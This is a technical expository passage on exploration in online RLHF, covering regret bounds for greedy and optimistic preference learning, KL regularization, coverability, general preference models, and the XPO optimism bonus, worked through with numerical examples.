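Wang and colleagues prove a bound of the same order for Bradley–Terry comparisons.

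Unlike online DPO, the comparison version of this algorithm, from Wu and colleagues, draws one response in each pair from the current policy and the other from the reference policy. In the three-response example, raters would therefore see C about once in 1,000 rounds instead of once in 1.5 million. XPO uses the same pairing. Xie and colleagues warn that drawing both responses from the current policy can prevent adequate exploration at small β even when the reference policy has good coverage.

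Wu and colleagues also prove that greedy learning succeeds on a fixed dataset, provided the data cover the reference policy. That proof relies on the same cap and involves no online sampling, which suggests that the online theorem also depends on the reference policy's coverage rather than on exploration by the learner.

In *Demystifying the Unreasonable Effectiveness of Greedy Alignment Methods*, Kang (2026) evaluates only the response that the reward model ranks first, rather than the whole randomized policy. Kang proves that the total loss from choosing this response stays bounded however long training runs, even when all sampled responses come from the current policy. The proof assumes that the true reward function is among the candidates and that under every candidate one response beats all others by a fixed margin. A candidate that ranks the wrong response first then predicts raters'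 choices measurably worse than the true function, and the chance that the learner still favors it falls exponentially as data accumulate. How long this takes depends on how often the data include comparisons that expose the error, which in the example are those between A and C. The result guarantees that the wait is finite, but not that it is short. Kang also stresses that alignment of this kind only reweights responses that the base model already supports.

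### The size of the constant

The theorems are consistent with Proposition 2.1 because they keep β fixed and let T grow. At β = 0.05, the factor $e^{2/\beta}$ is about $2.4 \times 10^{17}$. One round can add at most 2 to the regret on this reward scale, so the bound for greedy sampling is uninformative until training has passed $10^{18}$ rounds.

Wu and colleagues state their main result with a smaller factor, $e^{1/\beta}$, and leave open whether an exponential factor is necessary. Wang and colleagues traced the constants through that proof and got $e^{2/\beta}/\beta$ for Bradley–Terry comparisons. The construction in Proposition 2.1 shows that some exponential dependence on 1/β is necessary. Its policy stays at the reference policy, so drawing the second response from the reference changes nothing, and a greedy learner that breaks ties in the reference's favor fails in the same way. The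 size of the exponent is still unclear, since it is 1/(8β) in the proof of failure and 2/β in the proof of success.

Optimistic algorithms avoid the factor of $e^{2/\beta}$ in the guarantee for greedy sampling. Zhao and colleagues prove a bound for them that grows only in proportion to 1/β but depends on the complexity of the class of reward functions. Wang and colleagues measure this complexity by the eluder dimension, which is large when a learner can keep encountering responses on which reward functions that fit all the past data still disagree. Greedy sampling has the better guarantee when $e^{2/\beta} \log T$ is smaller than this dimension. With a dimension of 10,000 and T = 100,000 rounds, that requires β above about 0.3. This compares two upper bounds, and greedy sampling may do better than its bound.

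No algorithm helps much when β is very small. *Near-Optimal Regret for KL-Regularized Multi-Armed Bandits* (2026) proves that with K unrelated responses, every algorithm has a worst-case regret of order $\sqrt{KT}$, up to a logarithmic factor, once β falls below about $\sqrt{K/T}$. For 10 responses and 100,000 rounds, this threshold is 0.01. Above the threshold, the unavoidable regret is of order $(K/\beta)\log(\beta^2 T/K)$, so even the best algorithm's regret has a logarithmic factor, though not an exponential one.

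Regularization also changes which responses are worth finding. Moving all of a policy's probability to C incurs a regularization penalty of $\beta \log 1000$, or 0.35 at β = 0.05, while C's reward is only 0.4 higher than A's. Missing C lowers the average reward by 0.30 but the regularized objective by only 0.07. The next table repeats the calculation for other values of β, assuming that raters have already corrected B's score and the reward model still scores C at 0.2.

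| β | Samples needed to see C once | C's probability under the best policy | Regret from missing C | $e^{2/\beta}$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 2,200 | 0.2% | 0.0005 | 55 |
| 0.1 | 54,000 | 5% | 0.005 | 490 million |
| 0.05 | 3 million | 75% | 0.07 | $2.4 \times 10^{17}$ |
| 0.02 | 480 billion | almost 100% | 0.26 | $2.7 \times 10^{43}$ |

At β = 0.5 the policy samples C fairly often, but this hardly matters because the penalty keeps even the best policy from using C. At β = 0.02 the best policy would produce almost only C, but passive sampling will never find it. Strong regularization makes greedy sampling efficient partly because it lowers the standard the learner has to meet.

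### Where practical training lies

β alone does not settle which regime a training run is in. The cap assumes rewards between 0 and 1, and a reward model's scores can span a wider range, so the relevant quantity is the range divided by β. Under the Bradley–Terry model, raters who pick the best response over the worst 95% of the time imply a range of about 3. With β = 0.1, such a run behaves like one with β = 0.03 on the 0-to-1 scale, where the constant in the greedy bound is astronomical.

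Xie and colleagues argue that small β matters because it lets a model depart meaningfully from its starting point and produce new kinds of answers. They also point out that a guarantee for small β carries over to the reward without the penalty, which a bound with a factor of $e^{1/\beta}$ does not allow. A larger β limits the damage from an overrated response, as it did with B. A team that wants new mathematical proofs probably needs responses that the base model gives once in a million tries, while a team that wants a polite and competent version of its base model may never need them.

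The simulations mostly test easy settings. Wu and colleagues tested β = 1 with six possible responses and found that greedy sampling had only slightly higher regret than optimistic methods. At β = 1, no response's probability can change by more than a factor of 2.7, which leaves little room for either method to fail. Wang and colleagues varied β from 2 down to 0.0005 in a synthetic problem with three prompts, three responses and five candidate reward functions, in which the learner observed rewards instead of comparisons. Over 5,000 rounds, greedy sampling had substantially lower regret than optimism at large and moderate β. Optimism did better at small β because the greedy policy sometimes stayed concentrated on inferior responses.

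The evidence that an exploration bonus helps language models is thin. Xie and colleagues ran three rounds of iterative DPO on an 8-billion-parameter Llama 3 model, with and without their bonus. After the last round, the version with the bonus scored 29.4 on AlpacaEval 2, against 27.3 without it, and 27.2 on Arena-Hard, against 24.9. It had been slightly behind on both after the first round. They caution that runs with different random seeds can differ by 3 to 4 points, which is more than either gap.

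The gains from passive collection in the previous section don't settle the question either. A rising win rate shows that the loop found better responses than the starting model's, but it doesn't measure responses that the policy never produces. Detecting good responses that the policy missed would require comparing passive and deliberate exploration in the same language model at several values of β, and none of these papers reports that comparison.

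## Regret guarantees and the assumptions behind them

Optimistic algorithms are meant to reach responses such as C without waiting for the reference policy to produce them. Several groups have proved that they do by bounding regret under assumptions about rewards, raters and computation.

### How to read a regret bound

Over $T$ rounds of collection, training produces the policies $\pi_1, \dots, \pi_T$, and the cumulative regret is

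$$\mathrm{Reg}(T) = \sum_{t=1}^{T} \big[J(\pi^*) - J(\pi_t)\big].$$

If the policies never improve, this sum grows in proportion to $T$. A typical theorem shows that, with probability at least $1-\delta$, it stays below $c\sqrt{T}$, where $c$ depends on how hard the problem is. The average shortfall is then at most $c/\sqrt{T}$, and at least one policy, not necessarily the last, does no worse than that average. The main online theorems of Xiong and colleagues apply only to some unspecified round, so their algorithm picks the best policy on a validation set. The label counts in the theorems leave out the labels for that set.

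Getting the shortfall below ε takes $c^2/\varepsilon^2$ rounds, so halving it takes four times as many labels. The shortfall shrinks this slowly because raters' choices are noisy. If raters compare two nearly equal responses $n$ times, the share of votes for one of them has a standard error of $0.5/\sqrt{n}$. The logistic curve has a slope of 1/4 where the rewards are equal, so the estimated difference in reward has a standard error of $2/\sqrt{n}$, or 0.2 after 100 comparisons, 0.1 after 400 and 0.01 after 40,000.

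The logarithmic bounds in the previous section improve on this rate when β is fixed. Once the learner has collected the initial labels it needs, halving the shortfall takes only about twice as many labels.

### Rewards as weighted features

Xiong and colleagues treat the KL-regularized objective as a contextual bandit, meaning a bandit problem in which a random prompt arrives each time. They assume that the true reward is a weighted sum of $d$ known features of the prompt and response:

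$$r^*(x,y) = \langle \theta^*, \phi(x,y) \rangle, \qquad \|\phi(x,y)\| \le 1, \quad \|\theta^*\| \le B.$$

If the reward is linear in the features $\phi$, with weights $\theta^*$, a label on one response helps to predict the reward of every response with similar features. Each comparison gives information about $\theta^*$ along the direction $\Delta = \phi(x,y_1) - \phi(x,y_2)$. The learner accumulates these directions in a matrix $\Sigma = \lambda I + \sum \Delta\Delta^\top$, with a small positive $\lambda$, and its uncertainty about $\theta^*$ along a direction $v$ is $\|v\|_{\Sigma^{-1}} = \sqrt{v^\top \Sigma^{-1} v}$.

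Suppose each response in the running example has its own feature and λ is 1. The 375 second-round comparisons of A with B cut the uncertainty about the difference between them from 1.41 to 0.05. The uncertainty about the difference between A and C falls only from 1.41 to 1.22, and further comparisons of A with B will hardly change it.

With high probability, a predicted difference in reward is off by at most ρ times the uncertainty. The factor ρ is of order $\sqrt{d}/\gamma$, up to logarithms, where $\gamma = 1/(2 + e^{B} + e^{-B})$ is the slope of the logistic curve at a reward difference of $B$. If raters almost always agree about two responses, their votes carry little information about the size of the difference. The slope falls from 0.20 at $B = 1$ to 0.045 at $B = 3$. The number of labels the theorems require scales as $1/\gamma^2$, so it rises by a factor of about 19.

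For a *fixed dataset*, Xiong and colleagues use pessimism and subtract ρ times the uncertainty from each prediction. The pessimistic reward then almost never exceeds the true one. In the regret formula, this removes the average of $\hat r - r^*$ under the learned policy and leaves only the average under the best policy. Their theorem compares the learned policy $\hat\pi$ with any other policy π:

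$$J(\pi) - J(\hat\pi) \le 2\rho\, \big\|\, \mathbb{E}_x[\phi(x,\pi)] - \nu \,\big\|_{\Sigma^{-1}}.$$

Here $\phi(x,\pi)$ is the average feature vector of π's responses, and ν is usually the same average for the reference policy. The right-hand side, the coverage term, is small when the recorded comparisons are informative about the direction from the reference policy to π, so $\hat\pi$ does nearly as well as any policy the data cover well. If π is the reference policy, the term is zero, and $\hat\pi$ does at least as well as the reference however poor the data. This bound holds for a version that penalizes a policy's average features. Penalizing each response separately is easier to build into PPO but gives a weaker bound.

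In the *hybrid setting*, training starts from an existing dataset and then collects $T$ rounds of $m$ comparisons, each between the current policy and the reference policy. When the two sources are about equally large, the bound for the best round is, up to constants and logarithms,

$$J(\pi^*) - J(\pi_{t_0}) \lesssim \frac{d}{\gamma\sqrt{m}} + \frac{\rho\, C_{\mathrm{cov}}}{\sqrt{mT}}.$$

The constant $C_{\mathrm{cov}}$ is small when the old data already cover the direction from the reference policy to the best policy, $\pi^*$. Xiong and colleagues consider it realistic for the old and new datasets to be equal in size, since Meta's Llama 2 project started with 1.5 million public comparisons and collected about 1.4 million more. The bound does not account for any coverage that the new comparisons add. Xiong and colleagues argue informally for collecting them because, as the policy approaches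 $\pi^*$, comparing it with the reference policy measures exactly that direction.

*Deliberate exploration* removes the need for good initial data. One policy, the main agent, maximizes the fitted reward. A second policy, the enhancer, supplies the other response in each pair and is chosen to maximize uncertainty relative to the main agent. The enhancer's KL divergence from the main agent, multiplied by β, may not exceed the uncertainty it explores. In the running example, moving all of the probability to C makes this product about 0.75, while the uncertainty about C is 1.22 times ρ. The enhancer can therefore show C to raters in the next round.

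Xiong and colleagues prove that roughly $d \log d$ rounds of $d/(\gamma^2\varepsilon^2)$ comparisons each are enough to reach a shortfall of ε, regardless of the initial data. For 10 features, $B = 1$ and ε = 0.1, that is about 36 rounds of 26,000 comparisons, or more than 900,000 labels, ignoring constant factors. With 1,000 features, it is about 9,100 rounds, which would take 175 years at one round a week, the pace of Bai's group. Few projects could use the theorem as a plan, but it does show how the number of labels scales.

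Their experiments used three rounds. On a 3-billion-parameter model, with a 13-billion-parameter reward model as the simulated rater, offline DPO on about 77,000 comparisons scored 2.15. A hybrid run with 25,000 old and 52,000 new comparisons scored 2.67. An offline method with no new labels, which trained in several steps on samples scored by its own reward model, reached 2.59, so most of the gain did not depend on fresh labels. The hybrid run took its second response from the starting model, so it did not test the enhancer.

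### The optimism argument

Pessimism leaves the learner dependent on the data's coverage of the best policy. Under optimism, regret instead depends on reward errors for the policies the learner chooses. Wang, Liu and Jin (2023) give a clear version of the optimistic algorithm in *Is RLHF More Difficult than Standard RL?* The learner keeps every reward function that fits past comparisons nearly as well as the best-fitting one. From this set, it picks the reward function $r_t$ and policy $\pi_t$ that together give the highest predicted value. Raters then compare a response from $\pi_t$ with a fixed response drawn at the start.

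The proof, with the KL penalty included, has three steps.

1. With high probability the true reward $r^*$ is still in the set. The predicted value of $\pi_t$ is therefore at least $J(\pi^*)$, because the learner could have chosen $r^*$ and $\pi^*$.
2. The regret of the round is then at most the predicted value minus the true value of $\pi_t$. The penalties cancel, which leaves $\mathbb{E}_{\pi_t}[r_t - r^*]$.
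3. This average is over the responses that $\pi_t$ produces, and raters are about to judge those. If it is near zero, $\pi_t$ earns what $r_t$ predicted and is close to optimal. If it is large, the new labels count against $r_t$, and the learner eventually drops it.

In the running example, the data are consistent with a reward of 1 for C, so the optimistic policy gives C 75% of the time and raters confirm that it is excellent. If C had been as bad as B, the policy's regret would have been about 0.75 per round until a few dozen labels corrected the estimate. An optimistic policy incurs regret in this way for every response it overrates, so the guarantee depends on how many such responses there can be.

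### Why surprises run out

The previous section used the *eluder dimension* to compare greedy and optimistic learning. It is the length of the longest sequence of responses in which, for each response, two candidate reward functions nearly agree on all the earlier responses but clearly disagree on that one.

With $K$ unrelated responses the dimension is about $K$, since the responses already tried don't help predict the untried ones. A vocabulary of 50,000 tokens allows about $10^{470}$ different responses of 100 tokens, so a guarantee that depends on this dimension would be useless. With $d$ linear features the dimension is about $d$, however many responses exist. Xiong and colleagues use a lemma that bounds how often the uncertainty can be large. For directions of length at most 1 and λ = 1, the uncertainty can exceed 0.5 at most 68 times with three features and about 23,000 times with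 1,000.

For the optimistic algorithm, Wang, Liu and Jin prove that cumulative regret on the reward without the KL penalty is of order

$$\frac{1}{\gamma}\sqrt{d_E\, T \log\frac{|\mathcal{R}|\,T}{\delta}},$$

where $d_E$ is the eluder dimension and $|\mathcal{R}|$ the number of candidate reward functions. (The formula is for one-step problems. The general theorem has another term for learning how actions change the environment. A language model has nothing to learn there, since each new token simply extends the text.)

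*Coverability* limits surprises through the policies instead of the rewards. For a class Π of policies, it is

$$\min_{\mu}\; \max_{\pi \in \Pi,\, y}\; \frac{\pi(y \mid x)}{\mu(y \mid x)},$$

where μ can be any distribution over responses. Choosing μ in proportion to each response's highest probability under any policy gives the minimum, which equals the sum of those highest probabilities. For the reference policy, the policy that mostly produces B and the best policy, that sum is 0.998 + 0.75 + 0.75, or about 2.5, compared with a base-model coverage coefficient of 749.

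Low coverability limits regret because no policy in the class can give a response more than its probability under μ times the coverability. Once past policies have given a response that much probability in total, the collected data cover it for every later policy. Summed over all responses, the probability given before that point is at most about twice the coverability. The learner never needs to know μ. For a fixed β, the cap on probabilities from the previous section also limits coverability to $e^{1/\beta}$. At β = 0.05, that is about 485 million, and only more structure in the policy class can lower it. XPO's guarantee also relies on an exploration condition instead of the reference policy's coverage.

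### Turning comparisons back into rewards

Wang, Liu and Jin also show that many existing reinforcement-learning algorithms can learn from comparisons without modification. They put an interface between the algorithm and the raters. When the algorithm requests the reward of a response, the interface checks whether all the remaining candidate reward functions assign the response roughly the same value. If they do, the interface returns that value without consulting raters. Otherwise, raters compare the response with a fixed baseline many times, and the interface converts the share of votes into a reward by inverting the logistic curve. It then discards the candidates that fit the results badly.

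The algorithm needs as many samples as it would with observed rewards, provided it tolerates small errors in them. Raters see only the responses on which candidates disagree, and the number of labels is of order

$$\frac{d_E^2}{\gamma^2\, g(\varepsilon)^2},$$

where $g(\varepsilon)$ is the largest reward error the algorithm can tolerate while reaching a shortfall of ε. Usually it is proportional to ε, which again means four times the labels for half the error. The dimension here also has to allow for the constant that comparisons cannot pin down. For linear rewards this hardly matters. For a general class, the known bound on the dimension grows like 1/ε, and halving the error could then take sixteen times as many labels.

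The repeated comparisons are the least realistic part. Ignoring constants, with a dimension of 10 and rewards between 0 and 1, estimating one response's reward to within about 0.1 takes more than 100,000 independent votes on the same pair. Wang, Liu and Jin, discussing rankings of many responses, doubt that one person would judge copies of the same pair independently. The optimistic algorithm avoids the repetition by comparing each new response only once, and the number of labels it needs grows in proportion to the dimension.

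### Preferences that no single reward explains

The Bradley–Terry formula rules out circular preferences, but they can arise when raters disagree with one another, even if each rater is consistent. Suppose three equal groups of raters rank three answers X > Y > Z, Y > Z > X and Z > X > Y. Then two-thirds of all raters prefer X to Y, two-thirds prefer Y to Z and two-thirds prefer Z to X.

Ye, Xiong and colleagues (2024), in *Online Iterative Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback with General Preference Model*, drop the reward function. They work with $P^*(x,y_1,y_2)$, the probability that a rater prefers $y_1$ to $y_2$, and define a game between two policies:

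$$J(\pi_1,\pi_2) = \mathbb{E}\big[P^*(x,y_1,y_2)\big] - \beta\,\mathrm{KL}(\pi_1\|\pi_{\text{ref}}) + \beta\,\mathrm{KL}(\pi_2\|\pi_{\text{ref}}).$$

The policy $\pi_1$ maximizes its chance of winning the comparison, $\pi_2$ minimizes that chance, and both are penalized for deviating from the reference policy. The target is the equilibrium. Without the penalty, the equilibrium policy is called the *von Neumann winner*, a policy, often a random mixture, that wins at least half of its comparisons with any other policy.

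For example, suppose raters prefer X to Y 90% of the time, Y to Z 60% of the time, and Z to X 60% of the time. A Bradley–Terry model fitted to equal numbers of each pair ranks X first, although a policy that always gives X loses to Z in 60% of comparisons. The von Neumann winner gives Z two-thirds of the time and X and Y one-sixth each, and it wins half of its comparisons with each of the three.

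Wang, Liu and Jin find such a policy by letting two copies of a standard learning algorithm play against each other, with the raters' choices as rewards. Ye and colleagues add the KL penalty and prove results for fixed and fresh data. With $n$ existing comparisons and a pessimistic choice, the shortfall is at most

$$4\sqrt{\frac{2\,C \log(|\mathcal{P}|/\delta)}{n}},$$

where $|\mathcal{P}|$ is the number of candidate preference functions. The coverage coefficient $C$ compares how much a candidate differs from the fitted function on the data with how much it differs when the best policy faces its most awkward opponent. The data must therefore cover the best policy against *every* opponent, which is more than a reward model needs.

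Ye and colleagues expect this coefficient to become extremely large in practice. They cite probability ratios above $e^{25}$, or about 70 billion, between a trained policy and its starting point in Bai's experiments. In their own test, Google's Gemma-7B-it had an average KL divergence of 456.4 from Gemma-2B-it. Both figures measure differences between policies, whereas $C$ counts only the differences on which the candidate preference functions disagree. If those functions generalize well, $C$ could be far smaller than one would expect from the ratios.

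For fresh data, their algorithm again pairs a main agent with an enhancer. The number of rounds $T$ must be at least twice an eluder coefficient, and each round needs $18\,T \log(2T|\mathcal{P}|/\delta)/\varepsilon^2$ comparisons. With a coefficient of 10, a million candidate functions, ε = 0.1 and δ = 0.05, the minimum is 20 rounds of about 740,000 comparisons each. That is nearly 15 million in total, about ten times the number collected online for Llama 2. At ε = 0.05, the total would be 59 million.

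Their experiments support modeling pairs directly. With the same base model and data, a model that reads both answers together beat a Bradley–Terry reward model on the reasoning part of a benchmark, 80.7% to 74.2% for a small model and 94.8% to 87.8% for a larger one. Results on chat and safety were close. The advantage on reasoning is not necessarily due to circular preferences, since reading two solutions together may make errors easier to spot.

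Ye and colleagues also suggest that the roughly 70% accuracy of Bradley–Terry models shows how hard it is for these models to capture human preferences. This is weak evidence, because noise in the raters' choices alone limits accuracy to 73% when rewards run from 0 to 1.

### Five premises

Beneath their different algorithms, these guarantees rest on the same premises.

1. The model class contains the truth. Some candidate reward or preference function must match the real one.
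2. The comparisons come from stable raters, and their preferences are what the developers want the model to satisfy.
3. Surprises run out. The eluder dimension, coverability or a similar quantity is small compared with the number of labels.
4. The learner can carry out the sampling and optimization steps. Xie and colleagues consider the algorithms in both Ye's and Wang, Liu and Jin's papers infeasible to implement faithfully, and Xiong and colleagues call uncertainty estimation for neural networks an open problem.
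5. The project can pay for the labels that the bound requires.

The optimism proof uses the model class in its first step. If $r^*$ is not in the set, the highest predicted value can be lower than $J(\pi^*)$, and the proof no longer bounds the regret.

### When the truth is outside the class

The analysis in *Data-dependent Exploration for Online Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Zhang, Tang and colleagues, 2026) assumes that raters follow the Bradley–Terry model, that rewards are linear in known features, and that a finite class contains the true reward. To run the method on language models, Zhang and colleagues take features from a frozen model's last layer, average them over the response and reduce their dimension with a random projection. They also replace the exploration bonus's theoretical size with one scaled to past comparisons. Human preferences may not be linear in those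 features.

Reward errors cause little regret if they are small on every response. If the fitted reward is always within ζ of the true reward, each average in the regret formula is at most ζ, so the regret is at most 2ζ. More labels cannot remove this remainder. The tolerance $g(\varepsilon)$ in Wang, Liu and Jin's theorem covers such errors in the rewards that reach the learning algorithm, but the interface still requires a reward class that contains the true reward. It drops any candidate whose squared errors add up to more than $\varepsilon_0^2/4$, where $\varepsilon_0$ is its precision. If every candidate is off by at least $\varepsilon_0/10$ on each response that raters judge, none remains after about 25 responses, so the failure is at least visible.

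Uneven errors are worse. Suppose answers of 100, 200 and 300 words have true rewards of 0.3, 0.7 and 0.1, but the reward model can only add or subtract a fixed amount per 100 words. Early comparisons of 100 with 200 words make that amount positive, so with a small β the policy moves to 300 words, the worst length. Raters then compare 300 with 200 words. With equal numbers of both comparisons, the fitted amount becomes slightly negative, about −0.09, and the policy moves to 100 words. The new labels have raised the policy's true reward from 0.1 to 0.3, but the predicted reward can never be highest at 200 words, because a straight line peaks at one end.

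An exploration bonus would not help here. The uncertainty $\|v\|_{\Sigma^{-1}}$ depends on which comparisons raters have made, not on how well the model fits them, so it shrinks steadily while the error stays. Developers could detect the problem by checking the model's predictions for each kind of pair. The fitted model predicts that 48% of raters prefer 200 words to 100, but 60% do. About 70 comparisons would be enough to detect that gap at two standard errors. With a neural reward model, however, it is hard to know which kinds of pairs to check.

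When the model class is wrong, the best-fitting member also depends on the data, and online collection keeps changing the data. In the last example with X, Y and Z, X beats Y 90% of the time. Suppose each round compares the current favorite with the other two answers, and the learner refits a Bradley–Terry model to that round alone. When X is the favorite, the refit model ranks Z first. When Z is the favorite, it ranks Y first, and when Y is the favorite, it ranks X first again. Keeping the old comparisons would break this cycle, but the ranking would then depend on how often each pair had been compared.

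The curve that links rewards to votes is part of the model class too. Wang, Liu and Jin prove that if the curve is unknown, even with only two candidate curves, no amount of data may be enough to identify the best policy. The same holds if raters always choose the better response, because their votes then reveal the order of the rewards but not their sizes, which the KL-regularized solution needs. For example, raters who always prefer C to A and A to B are equally consistent with a reward of 0.6 or 0.9 for A. At β = 0.05, the best policy gives C 75% of the time in the first case and less than 1% in the second. Getting only the steepness of the curve wrong has the same effect as changing β, which developers tune anyway, but no choice of β corrects a wrong shape.

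A larger class is more likely to contain the true function, but it also leaves more ways for a function that fits past data to be wrong about new responses. In the example, replacing the straight line with a separate reward for each length fixes the error but adds features to learn. Ye and colleagues make the same trade-off when they replace the reward function with a general preference function, since that class includes every Bradley–Terry model and more. At the extreme, a class that can represent any reward has an eluder dimension as large as the number of responses.

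The severity of this conflict depends on the target. Xiong and colleagues point out that the number of labels in their theorems depends on the complexity of the reward, not the language model, and that even small models judge sentiment accurately. For politeness or sentiment, a modest class of reward functions may contain a close approximation of the truth and still have a low dimension. Overall helpfulness across all prompts is much harder, because representing it probably takes a large neural network, whose dimension developers cannot readily determine in advance.

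## Optimism bonuses in direct preference optimization

The optimistic learner in the previous section keeps a set of plausible reward functions and searches it for the most favorable one. That search is impractical with a language model. Xie and colleagues aim for the same effect by adding one term to the DPO loss, a method they call Exploratory Preference Optimization (XPO). Their derivation starts from the rewards that any DPO policy implies.

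### The reward model implied by a policy

For the best policy $\pi^*$, the closed-form solution of the KL-regularized objective can be rearranged into

$$\beta \log \frac{\pi^*(y \mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x)} = r^*(x,y) - V^*(x), \qquad V^*(x) = \beta \log Z(x).$$

$V^*(x)$ is the highest value of the objective on prompt $x$. Under the best policy, reward minus penalty equals $V^*(x)$ for every response. In the three-response example at β = 0.05, C has a reward of 1 and a penalty of 0.33 because it became 749 times as likely. A has a reward of 0.6 and a penalty of −0.07 because it became less likely, so reward minus penalty is 0.67 for both.

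Any other policy $\pi$ implies a reward for each response in the same way, up to a constant, and DPO fits these implied rewards to the raters' choices.

The "Q\*-approximation" in Xie and colleagues' subtitle is the same idea applied to tokens. Q\* is the best value of the objective that a model can still reach after choosing a particular next token. A policy's implied reward for a whole response equals the true reward, minus a constant, plus the sum of the policy's errors in these token-level values. Fitting whole responses therefore also fits the token values, so they do not need to be estimated separately. The identity holds for each response because adding a token extends the text in exactly one way. Xie and colleagues do not think the unmodified DPO loss suits problems in which the environment responds randomly.

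### Optimism as a lower probability for reference responses

Suppose $\pi$ is the exact optimum for some reward function $r_\pi$, and $V_\pi$ is the value that $\pi$ would have if $r_\pi$ were correct. Averaging the identity above over the reference policy's responses gives

$$V_\pi = \mathbb{E}_{y \sim \pi_{\text{ref}}}\big[r_\pi(x,y)\big] - \beta\, \mathbb{E}_{y \sim \pi_{\text{ref}}}\!\left[\log \frac{\pi(y \mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x)}\right].$$

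Comparisons determine $r_\pi$ only up to a constant, so we can set the reference policy's average reward to zero. Then $V_\pi$ is high exactly when $\pi$ gives the reference policy's responses a low log-probability. For $\pi$ to move away from those responses, its implied reward $r_\pi$ must be much higher for some other response.

XPO builds this into the loss. Let $y'_i$ be the response that the reference policy produced in round $i$. After $t$ rounds, the next policy is

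$$\pi_{t+1} = \arg\min_{\pi \in \Pi} \left\{ \alpha \sum_{i=1}^{t} \log \pi(y'_i \mid x_i) + \mathcal{L}_{\text{DPO}}(\pi) \right\}.$$

The first term is the exploration bonus, and α sets its strength. The second is the DPO loss on all the comparisons collected so far. The rest of the algorithm follows the collection loop described earlier, except that one response in each pair comes from the reference policy. The loop starts from the reference policy with no comparisons. After $T$ rounds, the learner keeps the policy with the highest value of the objective, estimated on validation data.

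In the example, raters have by now compared A with B many times but have never seen C. One candidate policy implies a reward of 0.2 for C and a second implies a reward of 1, but both imply the same difference between A and B, so their DPO losses are equal. The reference responses have an average log-probability of −0.03 under the first policy and −1.40 under the second, because the second produces A only 25% of the time. Any positive α therefore selects the second policy. It produces C in 75% of its responses, so raters see C in the next round.

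The size of α matters if C is bad. Suppose its true reward were 0, like B's. Raters would then prefer A to C 65% of the time, and each such comparison would count against the optimistic policy by about 0.12 on average. C appears in three-quarters of the rounds, so the evidence against the policy grows by about 0.09 per round. But each round also adds a reference response to the bonus, which favors the optimistic policy by about 1.4α. The evidence outweighs the bonus only if α is below about 0.07. With a larger α, the learner could keep producing a bad answer however often raters rejected it.

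### Why the other response comes from the reference policy

Xie and colleagues base their proof on an exact expression for regret. Let $e_\pi(y) = \beta \log(\pi(y)/\pi_{\text{ref}}(y)) - r^*(y)$ be the error in the reward that $\pi$ implies for $y$. Then

$$J(\pi^*) - J(\pi) = \underbrace{\beta\, \mathbb{E}_{\pi_{\text{ref}}}\big[\log \pi - \log \pi^*\big]}_{\text{missing optimism}} + \underbrace{\mathbb{E}_{y \sim \pi,\; y' \sim \pi_{\text{ref}}}\big[e_\pi(y) - e_\pi(y')\big]}_{\text{reward error}}.$$

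The proof takes two lines. By definition, $J(\pi)$ is the average of $-e_\pi$ over the policy's own responses. Because $V^*$ is the same for every response, $J(\pi^*)$ equals the average of $r^* - \beta \log(\pi^*/\pi_{\text{ref}})$ over the reference policy's responses. The formula follows from subtracting $J(\pi)$ from $J(\pi^*)$, then adding and subtracting the average of $\beta \log(\pi/\pi_{\text{ref}})$ over the same responses.

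The two parts correspond to the two failures in the example. When the policy mostly produced B, its regret was 0.75, almost all from reward error, which fresh labels can correct. After the second round, its regret was 0.07, almost all from missing optimism. More labels on the policy's own responses would hardly reduce this remaining regret, but the bonus acts on it directly.

The reward error is an average over pairs with one response from the current policy and one from the reference policy, and XPO's raters judge pairs of this kind. If both responses came from the current policy, raters might never compare the responses it favors with any others. Suppose the reference policy gives each of two answers half the time, with true rewards of 0.25 and 0.75, and the current policy's implied rewards are reversed. At β = 0.05, the current policy produces the worse answer more than 99.99% of the time,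 and two samples from it differ for only one prompt in 11,000. The bonus doesn't help, because the mistaken policy and the correct one are equally far from the reference. If one response comes from the reference policy instead, raters compare the two answers in half of all rounds.

The proof also holds if any other fixed policy, or a random mixture of all past policies, replaces the reference policy, provided that the responses in the bonus come from the same source.

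In practice, researchers have favored pairs drawn from the current policy, as Xie and colleagues describe doing in their experiment. Zhang and colleagues used their own bonus to compare this design with mixed pairs, which include one response from the reference policy. After three iterations, policies trained on pairs from the current policy had a win rate of 92.5% and an average reward of 0.21, against 91.7% and −2.63 for mixed pairs. Zhang and colleagues suggest that a trained policy beats the reference policy too easily for the comparison to be very informative. The newer response in their mixed pairs also came from the previous iteration's policy, so stale samples may explain part of the difference.

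### Theorem 3.1

The guarantee assumes that raters follow the Bradley–Terry model, with rewards between 0 and $R_{\max}$, and that the policy class Π contains the best policy. It also assumes that no policy in Π changes the log-probability of any response by more than $V_{\max}/\beta$ relative to the reference. Without this limit, the bonus could raise C's implied reward without bound as long as no rater had seen C. For policies that are optimal for some reward function on the same scale, $V_{\max}$ is about $R_{\max}$.

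With α set to a specific value that shrinks like $1/\sqrt{T}$, the policy $\hat\pi$ returned after $T$ comparisons satisfies, with probability at least $1-\delta$ and up to a constant,

$$J(\pi^*) - J(\hat\pi) \lesssim (V_{\max} + R_{\max})\, e^{2R_{\max}} \sqrt{\frac{C_{\mathrm{cov}}(\Pi)\, \log(|\Pi|T/\delta)\, \log^2 T}{T}}.$$

$C_{\mathrm{cov}}(\Pi)$ is the coverability of the policy class. The proof bounds the reward error on the current policy's responses by the error on the pairs that raters have already judged, with a penalty proportional to coverability. The best policy has no missing optimism and no reward error, so the policy that minimizes the loss does about as well, apart from errors due to the limited number of labels.

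The theorem's main result is that its bound contains no factor of $e^{1/\beta}$. Coverability is at most 2 in the two-response problem where online DPO fails for an exponentially long time, so XPO's bound stays moderate there for any β.

The factor $e^{2R_{\max}}$ arises because the proof must convert accurate predictions of votes into accurate rewards, and the size of a large reward difference is hard to infer from votes, as the previous section explained. Xie and colleagues call an exponential dependence on the reward range intrinsic to the Bradley–Terry model and note that all earlier guarantees for that model have one.

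The number of labels grows with the square of this factor, and that square is about 55 for a reward range of 1 and 163,000 for a range of 3. Some of this 3,000-fold increase may come from the proof, since the same change in range raises the label counts in the previous section's theorems only about 19-fold. POPO, a 2025 method, avoids the exponential factor by measuring regret in win probabilities instead of rewards.

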